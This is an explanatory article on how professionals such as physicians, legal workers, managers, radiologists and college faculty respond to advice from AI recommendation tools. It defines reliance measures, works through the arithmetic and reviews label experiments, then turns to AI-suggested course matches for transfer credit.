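# How professionals' perceptions shape the adoption of AI recommendation tools

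## What does it mean to adopt an AI recommendation tool, and how is it measured?

An AI recommendation tool is software that suggests an answer or an action to a professional, who makes the final decision. Hospitals, colleges, courts and retailers use such tools. A radiologist may see a suggested diagnosis beside a scan, a college registrar may see a likely match for a course on an incoming student's transcript, and a judge may see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Each can accept, alter or ignore the suggestion, so a tool that does well in tests may change little in practice.

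Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the question of whether experts will take good advice from a formula to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He argued that statistical rules predicted better than human experts and remarked that the experts did not believe it. People may refuse a tool because it is often wrong, or they may go by their beliefs about it, which may have little to do with its error rate. One such belief is perceived fit, the belief that the tool suits the task, the workflow and the duties of the job. Telling the two explanations apart requires some definitions and simple arithmetic, partly because researchers use the word "adoption" for several different quantities.

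### Purchase, adoption and reliance

A hospital can buy a diagnostic tool that its doctors never open. For this reason, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish adoption by an organisation from adoption by its staff. An organisation adopts a tool when it chooses to procure and deploy it. Adoption by a decision-maker is "the voluntary and consistent use of an AI tool" in their own workflow. Reliance is how far someone's judgment moves towards the tool's output after they consult it. Yu and colleagues express it as the rate at which people replace their initial judgments with the AI's recommendations.

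Adoption in this sense is voluntary, so a clerk who has to click through a suggestion before her software will close a file is using the tool but has not adopted it.

Different measures of adoption can give very different figures for the same tool. In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys a tool for 100 doctors with equal caseloads. Forty of them consult it in every case and accept 80% of its recommendations, while the other sixty never use it. The hospital can report that all its doctors have the tool, and the vendor can report 80% acceptance, but doctors accept the tool's recommendation in only 32% of the hospital's cases.

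Most experiments start at the last step of this sequence. The researcher puts a suggestion on the screen, so the participant can't avoid consulting it. This makes reliance easy to measure but doesn't show whether the same person would open the tool at work. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector to look for the causes of what they call an "adoption gap", in which the use of models lags behind their development.

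Trust is different from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A doctor may follow a tool she distrusts because she is short of time, or overrule one she trusts because she is confident in her own judgment. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of whether people act on a tool's advice.

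### Scoring the tool

Measured accuracy is how often the tool's output matches an agreed correct answer in a test. For a yes/no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, testers usually report sensitivity, the share of scans with a tumour that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of scans without a tumour that it clears.

A user's impression of a tool can be quite different from these scores. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour and the tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, it flags 45 of the 50 tumours and 95 of the 950 healthy scans. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but only 45 of its 140 flags, about a third, are correct. A radiologist who mostly remembers the flags will think the tool is usually wrong.

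Tools that offer a ranked list need another score, recall@k, which is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the top k suggestions. If the right answer comes first in 40 of 100 test cases, and somewhere in the first five in 70 of them, then recall@1 is 40% and recall@5 is 70%. *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption* (Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos, 2026) uses both measures to score a tool for course articulation, the formal decision that a course at one college counts as a given course at another. A suggestion is correct only if faculty at the State University of New York had already established the match, so a sound match that nobody has approved yet does not raise the tool's score.

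### Scoring the response

The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the professional accepts a suggestion. Some studies call it the adoption rate, which can be confused with regular use of the tool. The override rate is the share in which the professional rejects the suggestion. The two rates may not add up to 100% if professionals can also edit a suggestion or leave it on the screen without responding.

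Counting a suggestion as accepted whenever the final decision matches it overstates the tool's influence, because some decisions would match anyway. Suppose that on a yes/no task a tool is right in 85% of cases, and a professional who never looks at it is right in 70%. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 59.5% of cases and both are wrong in 4.5%, so they agree 64% of the time without the tool having any influence.

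Researchers avoid this problem by asking for an answer, showing the advice, then asking again. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system. It allows a cleaner measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the tool's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also does not count a case as evidence of reliance when the first judgment already agrees with the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own view.

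For answers on a numerical scale, such as a stock level or a sales forecast, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a manager first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45, she has moved 5 units out of a possible 20, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues give 0.5 as the general benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, because averaging two independent guesses tends to reduce error. In practice, people move only about 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. So when a study reports that professionals "discount" an AI, they may be treating it no worse than they treat a colleague.

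The formula can produce weights above 1 or below 0, and the weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. For example, if the first estimate is 58, the advice 60 and the final estimate 65, the weight is 3.5. Researchers handle these cases in various ways. Logg and colleagues set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, so a person who moved away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignored it.

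Choices of this kind can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts with advice from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI or a human expert. One calculation excluded rounds in which the advice lay within five units of the first forecast and limited the weights to the range from 0 to 1. The average weight on advice was then 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. A pooled regression on the single-adviser rounds, which gives more influence to rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice, produced weights of 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. The enterprise AI therefore ranked last by one method and first by the other. The regression's confidence intervals were wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI, 0.37 to 0.71 for the human), so the differences are not firm.

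### From acceptance to right decisions

How much does acceptance matter to the quality of the work? Suppose that a professional working alone is right in 70% of cases and a tool is right in 85%. She accepts 60% of its suggestions regardless of whether they are correct, and decides the rest herself. Her share of right decisions is

$$0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.79$$

or 79%. The developer now replaces the tool with a better one, right in 90% of cases, but it suits her work less well and she accepts only 30% of what it proposes:

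$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.76$$

The more accurate tool has led to fewer correct decisions, 76% against 79%. It would need an acceptance rate of 45% to match the other tool. Researchers are interested in perceptions because a few extra points of accuracy help little if users reject the tool's suggestions. But higher acceptance improves decisions only when the tool is more accurate than the person. If the tool were right in just 60% of cases, accepting 60% of its suggestions would lower her accuracy to 64%, below what she achieves alone.

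Now suppose she can partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The tool is right 85% of the time, so out of 1,000 suggestions she accepts 765 of the 850 right ones and 45 of the 150 wrong ones, or 81% overall. She decides the other 190 cases herself and gets 133 right, for a total of 898 right decisions, or about 90%. A colleague who also accepts 81% of suggestions, but regardless of whether they are right, makes the right decision about 82% of the time.

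| Tool's accuracy | What the professional accepts | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% of suggestions, blindly | 60% | 79% |
| 90% | 30% of suggestions, blindly | 30% | 76% |
| 85% | 81% of suggestions, blindly | 81% | about 82% |
| 85% | 90% of right and 30% of wrong suggestions | 81% | about 90% |

A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate could not tell the last two rows apart.

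These calculations assume that the professional's own accuracy is 70% in every case, including those where the tool fails. (They also assume that when she rejects a suggestion, she decides as if she had never seen it, so she may still reach the same answer.) The first assumption will often be wrong in real work, because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for everybody. Telling good suggestions from bad is worth less when people and tools fail on the same cases. If she is right in only 40% of the cases where the tool fails and in about 75% of the others, which keeps her average at 70%, her selective acceptance yields 87% right decisions, while accepting every suggestion still yields 82%.

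Schoeffer and colleagues use a stricter set-up, in which the decision is yes or no and overriding the tool means giving the opposite answer. The number of right decisions is then the number of correct suggestions the professional accepts plus the number of wrong ones she overrides, so her accuracy without the tool doesn't enter the calculation. An acceptance rate of 81% is therefore compatible with very different outcomes. If 85 of 100 suggestions are correct, she makes 96 right decisions at best, by overriding all 15 wrong suggestions and only 4 correct ones. At worst she makes 66, by accepting all 15 wrong suggestions and overriding 19 correct ones.

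### Good and bad reliance

No acceptance rate is right in itself (*Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 2026), so researchers judge reliance by whether the suggestion was correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns these into rates, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not switch to. Other researchers use the same terms for different fractions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, divides instead by all cases of initial disagreement. If a person and an AI disagree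 on 100 yes/no cases, and the person switches in 10 of the 20 where the AI is wrong, over-reliance is 50% by the first method and 10% by the second.

Two newer measures separate the two parts of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, a difference that a single acceptance rate would not show. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 measured relative AI reliance, 9 measured relative self-reliance, and 16 measured the accuracy of the final decision.

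Three further terms describe tendencies, and the literature is not always careful with them.

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good advice from another source. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term. Later writers often cite their paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 finding concerned people who had just seen an algorithm make mistakes.

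Algorithm appreciation is the reverse of algorithm aversion: giving an algorithm's advice more weight than equally good advice from a person. Logg and colleagues coined the term after finding that lay people gave identical numbers more weight when they were labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Both definitions specify equally good advice because a patient who prefers an experienced doctor to an unknown program may simply be choosing the better adviser.

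Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, including when the output is wrong. A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias, because someone who accepts 95% of the suggestions from a tool that is right 95% of the time may have checked every one.

### What people say, choose and do

Studies in this field collect evidence in different ways, so a percentage from one kind of study does not apply to another.

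Stated intention is the easiest measure of adoption to collect. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, "intended reliance" is participants' stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks after trying it. Stating an intention commits respondents to nothing, and they do it without a particular suggestion to accept or refuse. Logg and colleagues warn that people may endorse an adviser but not follow the advice, because they are attached to their own first judgment even when they recognise that another is more likely to be correct.

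Asking professionals to choose among a tool's suggestions in a survey comes closer to measuring adoption. Kwak and colleagues report an "adoption rate", the share of hypothetical scenarios in which college staff or faculty picked one of seven suggested courses as a suitable match. Respondents saw actual courses and could reject all seven, so their choices reflect a judgment about the suggestions as well as an attitude to AI. But their answers did not affect any student's credits, and the survey showed them the output of a tool they might never open at work. Seven options also give a professional more chances to find something acceptable than one would, so the rate is not comparable with an acceptance rate for a single diagnosis or risk score.

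Records of real use capture pressures that surveys leave out, such as the queue of waiting cases and the fear of blame. They are the only direct evidence of adoption in the sense of voluntary and regular use. But they seldom contain the data that the formulas above require. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI becomes involved, so there is no initial judgment to compare with the final one. Often there is also no agreed right answer, or it arrives months later. In those cases, a log might show that doctors accepted 70% of suggestions, but not whether they were right to accept them.

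Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from laboratory experiments, because these can supply both the participant's first judgment and the right answer. Their weakness is the choice of participants. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do tasks online), who were often judging things outside their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Crowd workers don't risk losing a professional licence, have no colleagues watching them, and will probably never see the tool again.

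## Do professionals treat the same advice differently when it comes from AI?

Professionals may reject an AI tool's advice because it comes from AI or because the advice is poor. Label experiments rule out the second reason by giving everyone the same advice. Researchers tell some participants that it comes from AI and others that it comes from another source, then compare how far each group follows it. Most of these experiments have used lay people, but a few research teams have run them with practising doctors, lawyers, police officers and managers. Their results conflict, partly because the teams compared AI with different sources of advice.

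### An AI prediction against a urine test

In the most detailed of these experiments, *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark at the end of 2025. The physicians came from about a fifth of the country's primary care clinics. Each judged six written cases of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics help only if bacteria are causing the symptoms. A laboratory culture can show whether they are, but it takes two to four days, so doctors usually decide from the symptoms and a dipstick, a quick urine test that detects signs of white blood cells.

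For each case, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and said whether she would prescribe an antibiotic. She then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. The result came from a dipstick for 193 physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for the other 179. The tool predicted the laboratory culture from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result, and the researchers asked the AI group to assume that it had clinical approval. They told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, and they decided at random whether each result was positive or negative.

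Those two percentages determine how far a result should change the physician's estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before the result} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a given result in an infected patient divided by the chance of seeing it in an uninfected one. It is 0.80/0.40, or 2, for a positive result and 0.20/0.60, or 1/3, for a negative result.

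Suppose the physician starts with a 50% estimate that a patient has an infection. Of 1,000 such patients, 500 have an infection. The result is positive for 400 of them and for 200 of the 500 without an infection. Since 400 of the 600 patients with a positive result have an infection, a positive result raises the estimate to 67%. Of the 400 patients with a negative result, 100 have an infection, so a negative result lowers the estimate to 25%. The negative result changes the estimate more, by 25 percentage points rather than 17, because the result is wrong for only 20% of patients with an infection but for 40% of those without one.

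Both groups received equally accurate results, so they should have changed their estimates equally. Physicians in the dipstick group changed theirs by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those in the AI group changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group responded to positive and negative results, relative to Bayes' rule. Applied to a physician who starts at 50%, their estimates give the following probabilities of infection:

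| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick group | 68% | 23% |
| AI group | 65% | 35% |
| AI group, excluding physicians who largely ignored the tool | 71% | 30% |

The dipstick group came close to the correct answer for both positive and negative results. The AI group's response to positive results was also statistically indistinguishable from Bayes' rule, so most of its shortfall came from negative results. These figures imply that the physicians on average treated the AI tool as if its sensitivity and specificity were both about 65%, although they had just read that the values were 80% and 60%.

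The gap between the groups probably wasn't due to physicians believing that the dipstick was the better test. Before they saw the stated figures, they tended to underrate it, putting its sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%. The gap was still 5.5 points among physicians who had underrated the dipstick on both measures.

A physician could also reasonably discount the AI tool's advice because it draws on the patient's history, which she should not count again if she has already used it in her first estimate. But the cases contained little history beyond the patient's age and diabetes status. Later in the experiment, these physicians also seldom corrected for overlapping evidence, even when the researchers reminded them of the overlap.

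### The physicians who ignored the tool

The AI group's average response was low mainly because a minority of physicians largely ignored the tool, rather than because everyone mildly distrusted it. Huang and colleagues classed physicians as non-adopters if their estimates moved by less than three percentage points in at least four of the six cases. Non-adopters made up 34.1% of the AI group, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who did use the AI tool responded to its positive results about as strongly as the dipstick group responded to positive dipsticks.

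The researchers linked the answers to Danish administrative registers to see how physicians who ignored the tool differed from the others. Non-adopters more often worked in clinics that relied heavily on telephone consultations, which the researchers describe as an outdated technology in Denmark, and less often in clinics that used microscopes a lot. There was weaker evidence that their clinics held fewer email and video consultations. Age, sex, clinic size and use of generative AI did not predict who ignored the tool, and neither did several measures of prescribing quality, such as how often a clinic departed from the guidelines on which antibiotic to try first.

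The evidence for the link with technology is suggestive but not strong. Huang and colleagues tested 25 characteristics, and only telephone consultations and microscopy passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 25 tests. The lack of a link with prescribing quality is consistent across the measures, which counts against the idea that only weaker doctors, or only the best ones, ignore AI.

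The physicians' own explanations suggest that their beliefs about the tool affected whether they used it. After the six cases, the researchers asked them to write down what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it had more data than they did, were more likely to have used it. Those who expressed scepticism ("I don't trust AI yet", one wrote) or complained that they could not see how it worked were less likely to have used it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice litigation is rare in Denmark. The physicians wrote these comments after making their decisions, so some may be justifications rather than the actual reasons.

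### Mistakes among the physicians who used it

Physicians who used the AI tool still gave negative results too little weight, a mistake the dipstick group avoided. In the AI group as a whole, positive and negative results shifted estimates by almost the same amount in log-odds, as if the two were equally informative.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical students learn that a highly sensitive test is good at ruling a disease out, and Danish doctors learn this about the dipstick in particular. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and they did not derive one from reading its sensitivity and specificity.

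Physicians may also discount a reassuring result from an unfamiliar source because they fear missing an infection. The authors argue that this fear would make physicians respond less to negative results than to positive ones, whereas they responded equally to both. But the equal responses do not rule out this fear, because negative results warrant a larger response and moderate caution could have reduced it to the same level as the response to positive results.

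The second part of the experiment tested whether physicians count the same evidence twice. They judged three more cases, all with mild symptoms, and this time saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI tool had used the dipstick result and others that it had not. If the tool has already used the dipstick result, that result adds little or no information to the tool's own.

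In one version, the AI tool kept its 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and the dipstick had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the AI tool and 1.4 for the dipstick. If the two results are independent, the ratios multiply to 2.8, so two positive results should raise a physician's probability estimate from 50% to 74%. If the AI tool has already made full use of the dipstick result, her estimate should rise only to 67%.

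Physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the evidence overlapped. By Bayes' rule, their estimates should have moved 7.3 percentage points less on average when it did, but the difference was only 0.2 points, even though a reminder appeared on every screen. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Huang and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with radiologists also found it. More than three quarters of the Danish physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. Fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI tool, and excluding those physicians did not change the finding.

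There is some evidence that these mistakes affected treatment. Physicians prescribed antibiotics in 14% of cases after a negative dipstick. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher after a negative AI result, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about 9 times in 100 if the label had no effect. The evidence is somewhat stronger for physicians who had intended to prescribe before they saw a negative result. They changed their minds in 40% of cases in the dipstick group, and about 15 percentage points less often in the AI group (p = 0.037). Double counting also had an effect. When a positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result that already included it, prescribing roughly doubled from a base of 8%, although this comparison rests on only 130 judgments by 80 physicians.

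All of these differences point towards more antibiotics, which matters because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. They don't show that the extra prescriptions were wrong, since the patients were invented and had no true diagnosis. The direction also depends on which result of the test is more informative. If the positive result were more informative, the same habit of treating both results alike could lead doctors to prescribe too little.

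### Experiments that favour the algorithm

In the experiments behind the term "algorithm appreciation", unlike in the Danish study, people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. In one of them, Logg and colleagues asked 202 lay people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. The estimate was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26).

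Researchers in the field did not expect this. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, and offered them a chance to win a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

Experts responded differently. Logg and colleagues gave the weight-guessing task and three forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security. One question was whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and this hurt their accuracy. Their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was labeled as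 coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labeled as coming from a person. Logg and colleagues conclude that algorithmic advice "falls on deaf expert ears". But the professionals discounted advice from people nearly as much, so the result shows a reluctance to take advice more than an aversion to algorithms.

Professionals in criminal justice behaved more like the lay participants. In late 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or law enforcement. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% had worked as paralegals and 29% in law enforcement. Only 3% had been judges. (Some had held more than one kind of job.)

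In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of defendants from Florida and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They could then revise their answer after seeing a second estimate. Kennedy and colleagues attributed the same second estimate to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, to a judge with more than ten years' experience, or to an algorithm. In 79% of the judgments, respondents gave the advice less weight than their own estimate. Still, they gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. When the researchers instead measured the distance between the final answer and the advice, the difference between the algorithm and the judge was no longer statistically significant.

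The size of that lead is hard to interpret because the labels also described the evidence behind the advice. The algorithm drew on "thousands of past defendant records", while the judge was one person with a career's experience. A respondent could reasonably expect the algorithm to be more accurate, even though the estimate was the same. This may not be algorithm appreciation in the strict sense, which requires the advice to be equally good, but it shows that these professionals had no general reluctance to use an algorithm's estimate.

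In the second experiment, respondents imagined that they were judges deciding whether to issue a search warrant. Someone or something was "75% (probable) sure" of having recognised a robbery suspect. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the identification came from a facial recognition program than when it came from an anonymous informant who had watched the same surveillance footage. An eyewitness who had looked through police photographs was as persuasive as the program. (The article's introduction describes the program as more persuasive than the eyewitness, but the results show no significant difference.)

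The third experiment, on sentencing, had the least favourable result for the algorithm. A defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, and an adviser recommended 2 years. Respondents chose sentences closest to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or the prosecutors. Their sentences were further from it, by about the same amount, when it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge.

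### Experiments in which the label changed little

In *Not So Averse After All* (2025), Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz suspect that the usual experimental method exaggerates aversion to algorithms. They argue that people who have made their own forecast feel that they own it and also know the reasons for it, so they may refuse to exchange it for an algorithm's because they are attached to their own work. Logg and colleagues have evidence for such an effect. When participants chose which forecast would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's over their own.

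This objection applies to experiments in which people choose between their own answer and a machine's. It does not explain the Danish result, because physicians in both groups made a first estimate and had the same reason to defend it.

Kotzian and colleagues gave 138 business practitioners two forecasts of sales growth and asked them to report a single figure to top management. One forecast, 4.2%, came from a management accountant. The other, 5.9%, came from either a second accountant or an AI. Some participants saw records showing that the two sources had been equally accurate, while others saw records showing that the second source had been much more accurate.

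Whether the second source was labelled an AI or an accountant made no significant difference. When the two sources had equal records, the average reported forecast was 4.66% if the second source was an AI and 4.70% if it was an accountant. When the second source had the better record, the averages were 4.71% for an AI and 4.88% for an accountant. On average, participants moved between about a quarter and two fifths of the way from the first forecast to the second. In every condition they stayed closer to the first accountant's forecast, even when the second source had made less than half as much error.

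With only about 35 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate aversion to AI advice. When the AI had the better record, the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.34% to 5.07%, which covers everything from almost ignoring the AI to giving it half the weight. The participants were also a mixed group, only 19% of whom worked in management accounting.

Kotzian and colleagues propose that aversion works through attention, and that people notice a good record less readily when it belongs to an algorithm. Participants rated which source had performed better on a seven-point scale. An objectively better record raised the rating by 0.46 points for an accountant and 0.21 points for an AI. The first increase is only weakly significant (p < 0.1) and the second is not significant, so this is weak evidence that the two differ. Kotzian and colleagues report the same pattern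 in a second experiment with 204 practitioners and a wider gap in accuracy. If the pattern is real, publishing a tool's test results may increase its adoption less than developers hope.

In an older experiment, labeling advice as coming from AI rather than a human changed only what some doctors said about it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who had less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of the cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

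Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the other physicians did not. The stated source did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final diagnosis in either group. The quality of the advice mattered far more, whatever its source. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians performed about 38% better.

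The radiologists thought less of the AI's advice but relied on it just as much. A hospital that surveyed them would have predicted resistance that did not appear in their diagnoses. The study predates the spread of chatbots, and doctors' opinions of AI may have changed since then, but it still shows that professionals' opinions of advice may not predict whether they follow it.

Kennedy and colleagues noticed similar contradictions among individual respondents. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" and gave the advice no weight. These are selected examples, not a measured correlation. In the Danish experiment, however, the physicians' comments did predict their behaviour.

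### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the experiments with professionals differ most obviously in what they compared with AI.

| Experiment | Participants | AI compared with | Response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Dipstick test | 41% smaller change in estimate |
| Kennedy and colleagues, reoffending | Legal and law enforcement professionals | Experienced judge | About 6% more weight |
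| Kennedy and colleagues, search warrant | Same | Eyewitness | No significant difference |
| Kennedy and colleagues, sentencing | Same | Probation officer | Answers further from the advice |
| Kotzian and colleagues | Business practitioners | Second accountant | No significant difference |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | Experienced radiologist | Lower ratings, similar diagnostic accuracy |
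| Logg and colleagues | National security professionals | Other people | Little weight on either source |

The Danish experiment, in which professionals discounted AI advice the most, was the only one to compare AI with a physical test rather than with people. Doctors have used that test, the dipstick, throughout their careers, and the profession agrees on how to read it. The experiment shows that physicians trust a new AI tool less than an established instrument. It doesn't show that they would trust it less than a colleague or a new chemical test with the same accuracy. To separate distrust of AI from distrust of novelty, researchers would need to add a group that receives results from an unfamiliar test.

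Even the same group of people may prefer AI or human advice depending on which human source the AI is compared with. Kennedy and colleagues' respondents favoured the algorithm over a survey of their peers when predicting crime, but favoured a probation officer over the algorithm when choosing a sentence. This may be partly because of the adviser's motives. Prosecutors usually want longer sentences, so a recommendation of only two years from a prosecutor is a concession, while the same recommendation from an algorithm can't be read that way.

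Familiarity with the tool could explain some of the same pattern. American courts and police already use risk scores and facial recognition, whereas algorithms that recommend sentences are not yet in use there. But the sentencing task also asked for a judgment about punishment rather than a forecast, and it used different human advisers. Interviews that Kennedy and colleagues held before the survey also suggested that most legal professionals did not recognise the tools they already used as algorithms or AI. In Denmark, physicians who used generative AI were no more likely to use the diagnostic tool. The relevant experience may be in reading a particular kind of result, not in using AI generally.

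Expertise has a clearer effect on how much advice people take than on whose advice they prefer. The national security professionals discounted advice regardless of its source. The legal and law enforcement professionals gave advice less than half the weight in 79% of judgments, compared with 72% in a similar experiment on the general public. Yet their preference for the algorithm over the judge was about the same size as the public's. Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between police, paralegals and lawyers, and had too few judges to test. Only the radiologists' ratings suggest that experts object to AI in particular, but those ratings did not carry over into their diagnoses.

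The results show no clear trend over time. Kennedy and colleagues finished their survey a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT and found no aversion, while the Danish physicians, surveyed three years later, showed the most aversion.

All of these experiments used hypothetical cases or forecasts made for a small reward, so no answer affected a real patient or defendant. Huang and colleagues paid physicians a flat fee of about $78 each, regardless of their answers. Kotzian and colleagues paid more for accurate forecasts, and Logg and colleagues gave accurate participants better chances in a raffle. Kotzian and colleagues expect that higher stakes would push managers towards the human forecast, because they could share the blame with a colleague if the forecast was wrong. A manager might equally feel safer following a system that the company had approved. None of the five teams varied the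 stakes, so their results can't show which pressure is stronger.

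## How did college staff and faculty judge AI suggestions for transfer credit?

When a student transfers between American colleges, the new college decides which of her old courses count towards her degree, and she may have to retake any that it does not recognise. Colleges make many of these decisions in advance, through a process called course articulation. Kwak and colleagues asked people who do this work to judge suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions were the model's real output, whereas most of the label experiments only labelled advice from elsewhere as "AI".

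### Who decides that two courses match

The college that teaches the original courses usually starts the process. It chooses the courses it wants another college to recognise and sends descriptions of their content. Staff and faculty at the receiving college compare these with their own courses and accept, modify or deny the request. Faculty typically make the final decision.

The receiving college has most of the power over transfer credit. *Faculty Characteristics and Views* (Logue, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 survey of 3,871 faculty at the City University of New York (CUNY), some at community colleges, which offer two-year associate degrees, and others at colleges that award bachelor's degrees. More than half of each group said that faculty at their own college should make the final decision on transfer credit. In practice, faculty at the bachelor's colleges make all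 of these decisions.

Many faculty at the bachelor's colleges know little about transfer. On average, they rated their confidence in their knowledge of transfer policies at 3.2 out of 7. Two thirds did not know what share of their college's graduates had transferred from a community college (43%).

Even well-informed reviewers can disagree about whether two courses match. Isaiah Vance, who oversees advising at Texas A&M University, gave an example in Government Technology's *University-Developed AI Tool Helps Simplify Transfer Process*. The university requires a course on Texas government. A professor who thinks students should learn about Texas in particular would refuse credit for a course on Georgia's government, while one who wants them to learn how state governments work might grant it.

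Reviewers' opinions of the other college can matter too. Logue and colleagues asked whether students learn more in an associate-degree course or a bachelor's-degree course with the same name. On a scale from 1 (the associate-degree course) to 7 (the bachelor's-degree course), faculty at bachelor's colleges averaged 5.4 and community college faculty 4.5. The American Association of Collegiate Registrars and Admissions Officers' *September 2025 Research Updates and News* (2025) describes a similar finding by the research organisation MDRC, that faculty may base credit decisions on how a college delivered a course rather than on its content.

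These disagreements affect how researchers score AI tools, because the "correct" answers in their tests are past faculty decisions.

### Why the volume of work invites automation

Nobody could compare every pair of courses in a large system by hand. Pardos (2024), in *AI for Adaptive Tutoring and Transfer Student Success*, estimated that one California community college and one University of California campus have 35,000 possible matches, and that all 116 community colleges and the university's nine campuses have about 36 million. Kwak and colleagues, who include Pardos, give a total of at least 63 million. Both totals leave out private colleges and colleges in other states, and every college adds new courses each term. Most of these pairs, such as ceramics and calculus, are obviously not matches, so a tool could save a lot of work by producing a good shortlist.

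The manual process is expensive. Alabama spent $1.2 million to set up its articulation programme in 1994, then $500,000 a year from 1998 to 2008 to maintain and improve it. About 70% of the articulation experts surveyed by Xu, Pardos and Pai (2023) named excessive workload as a major challenge.

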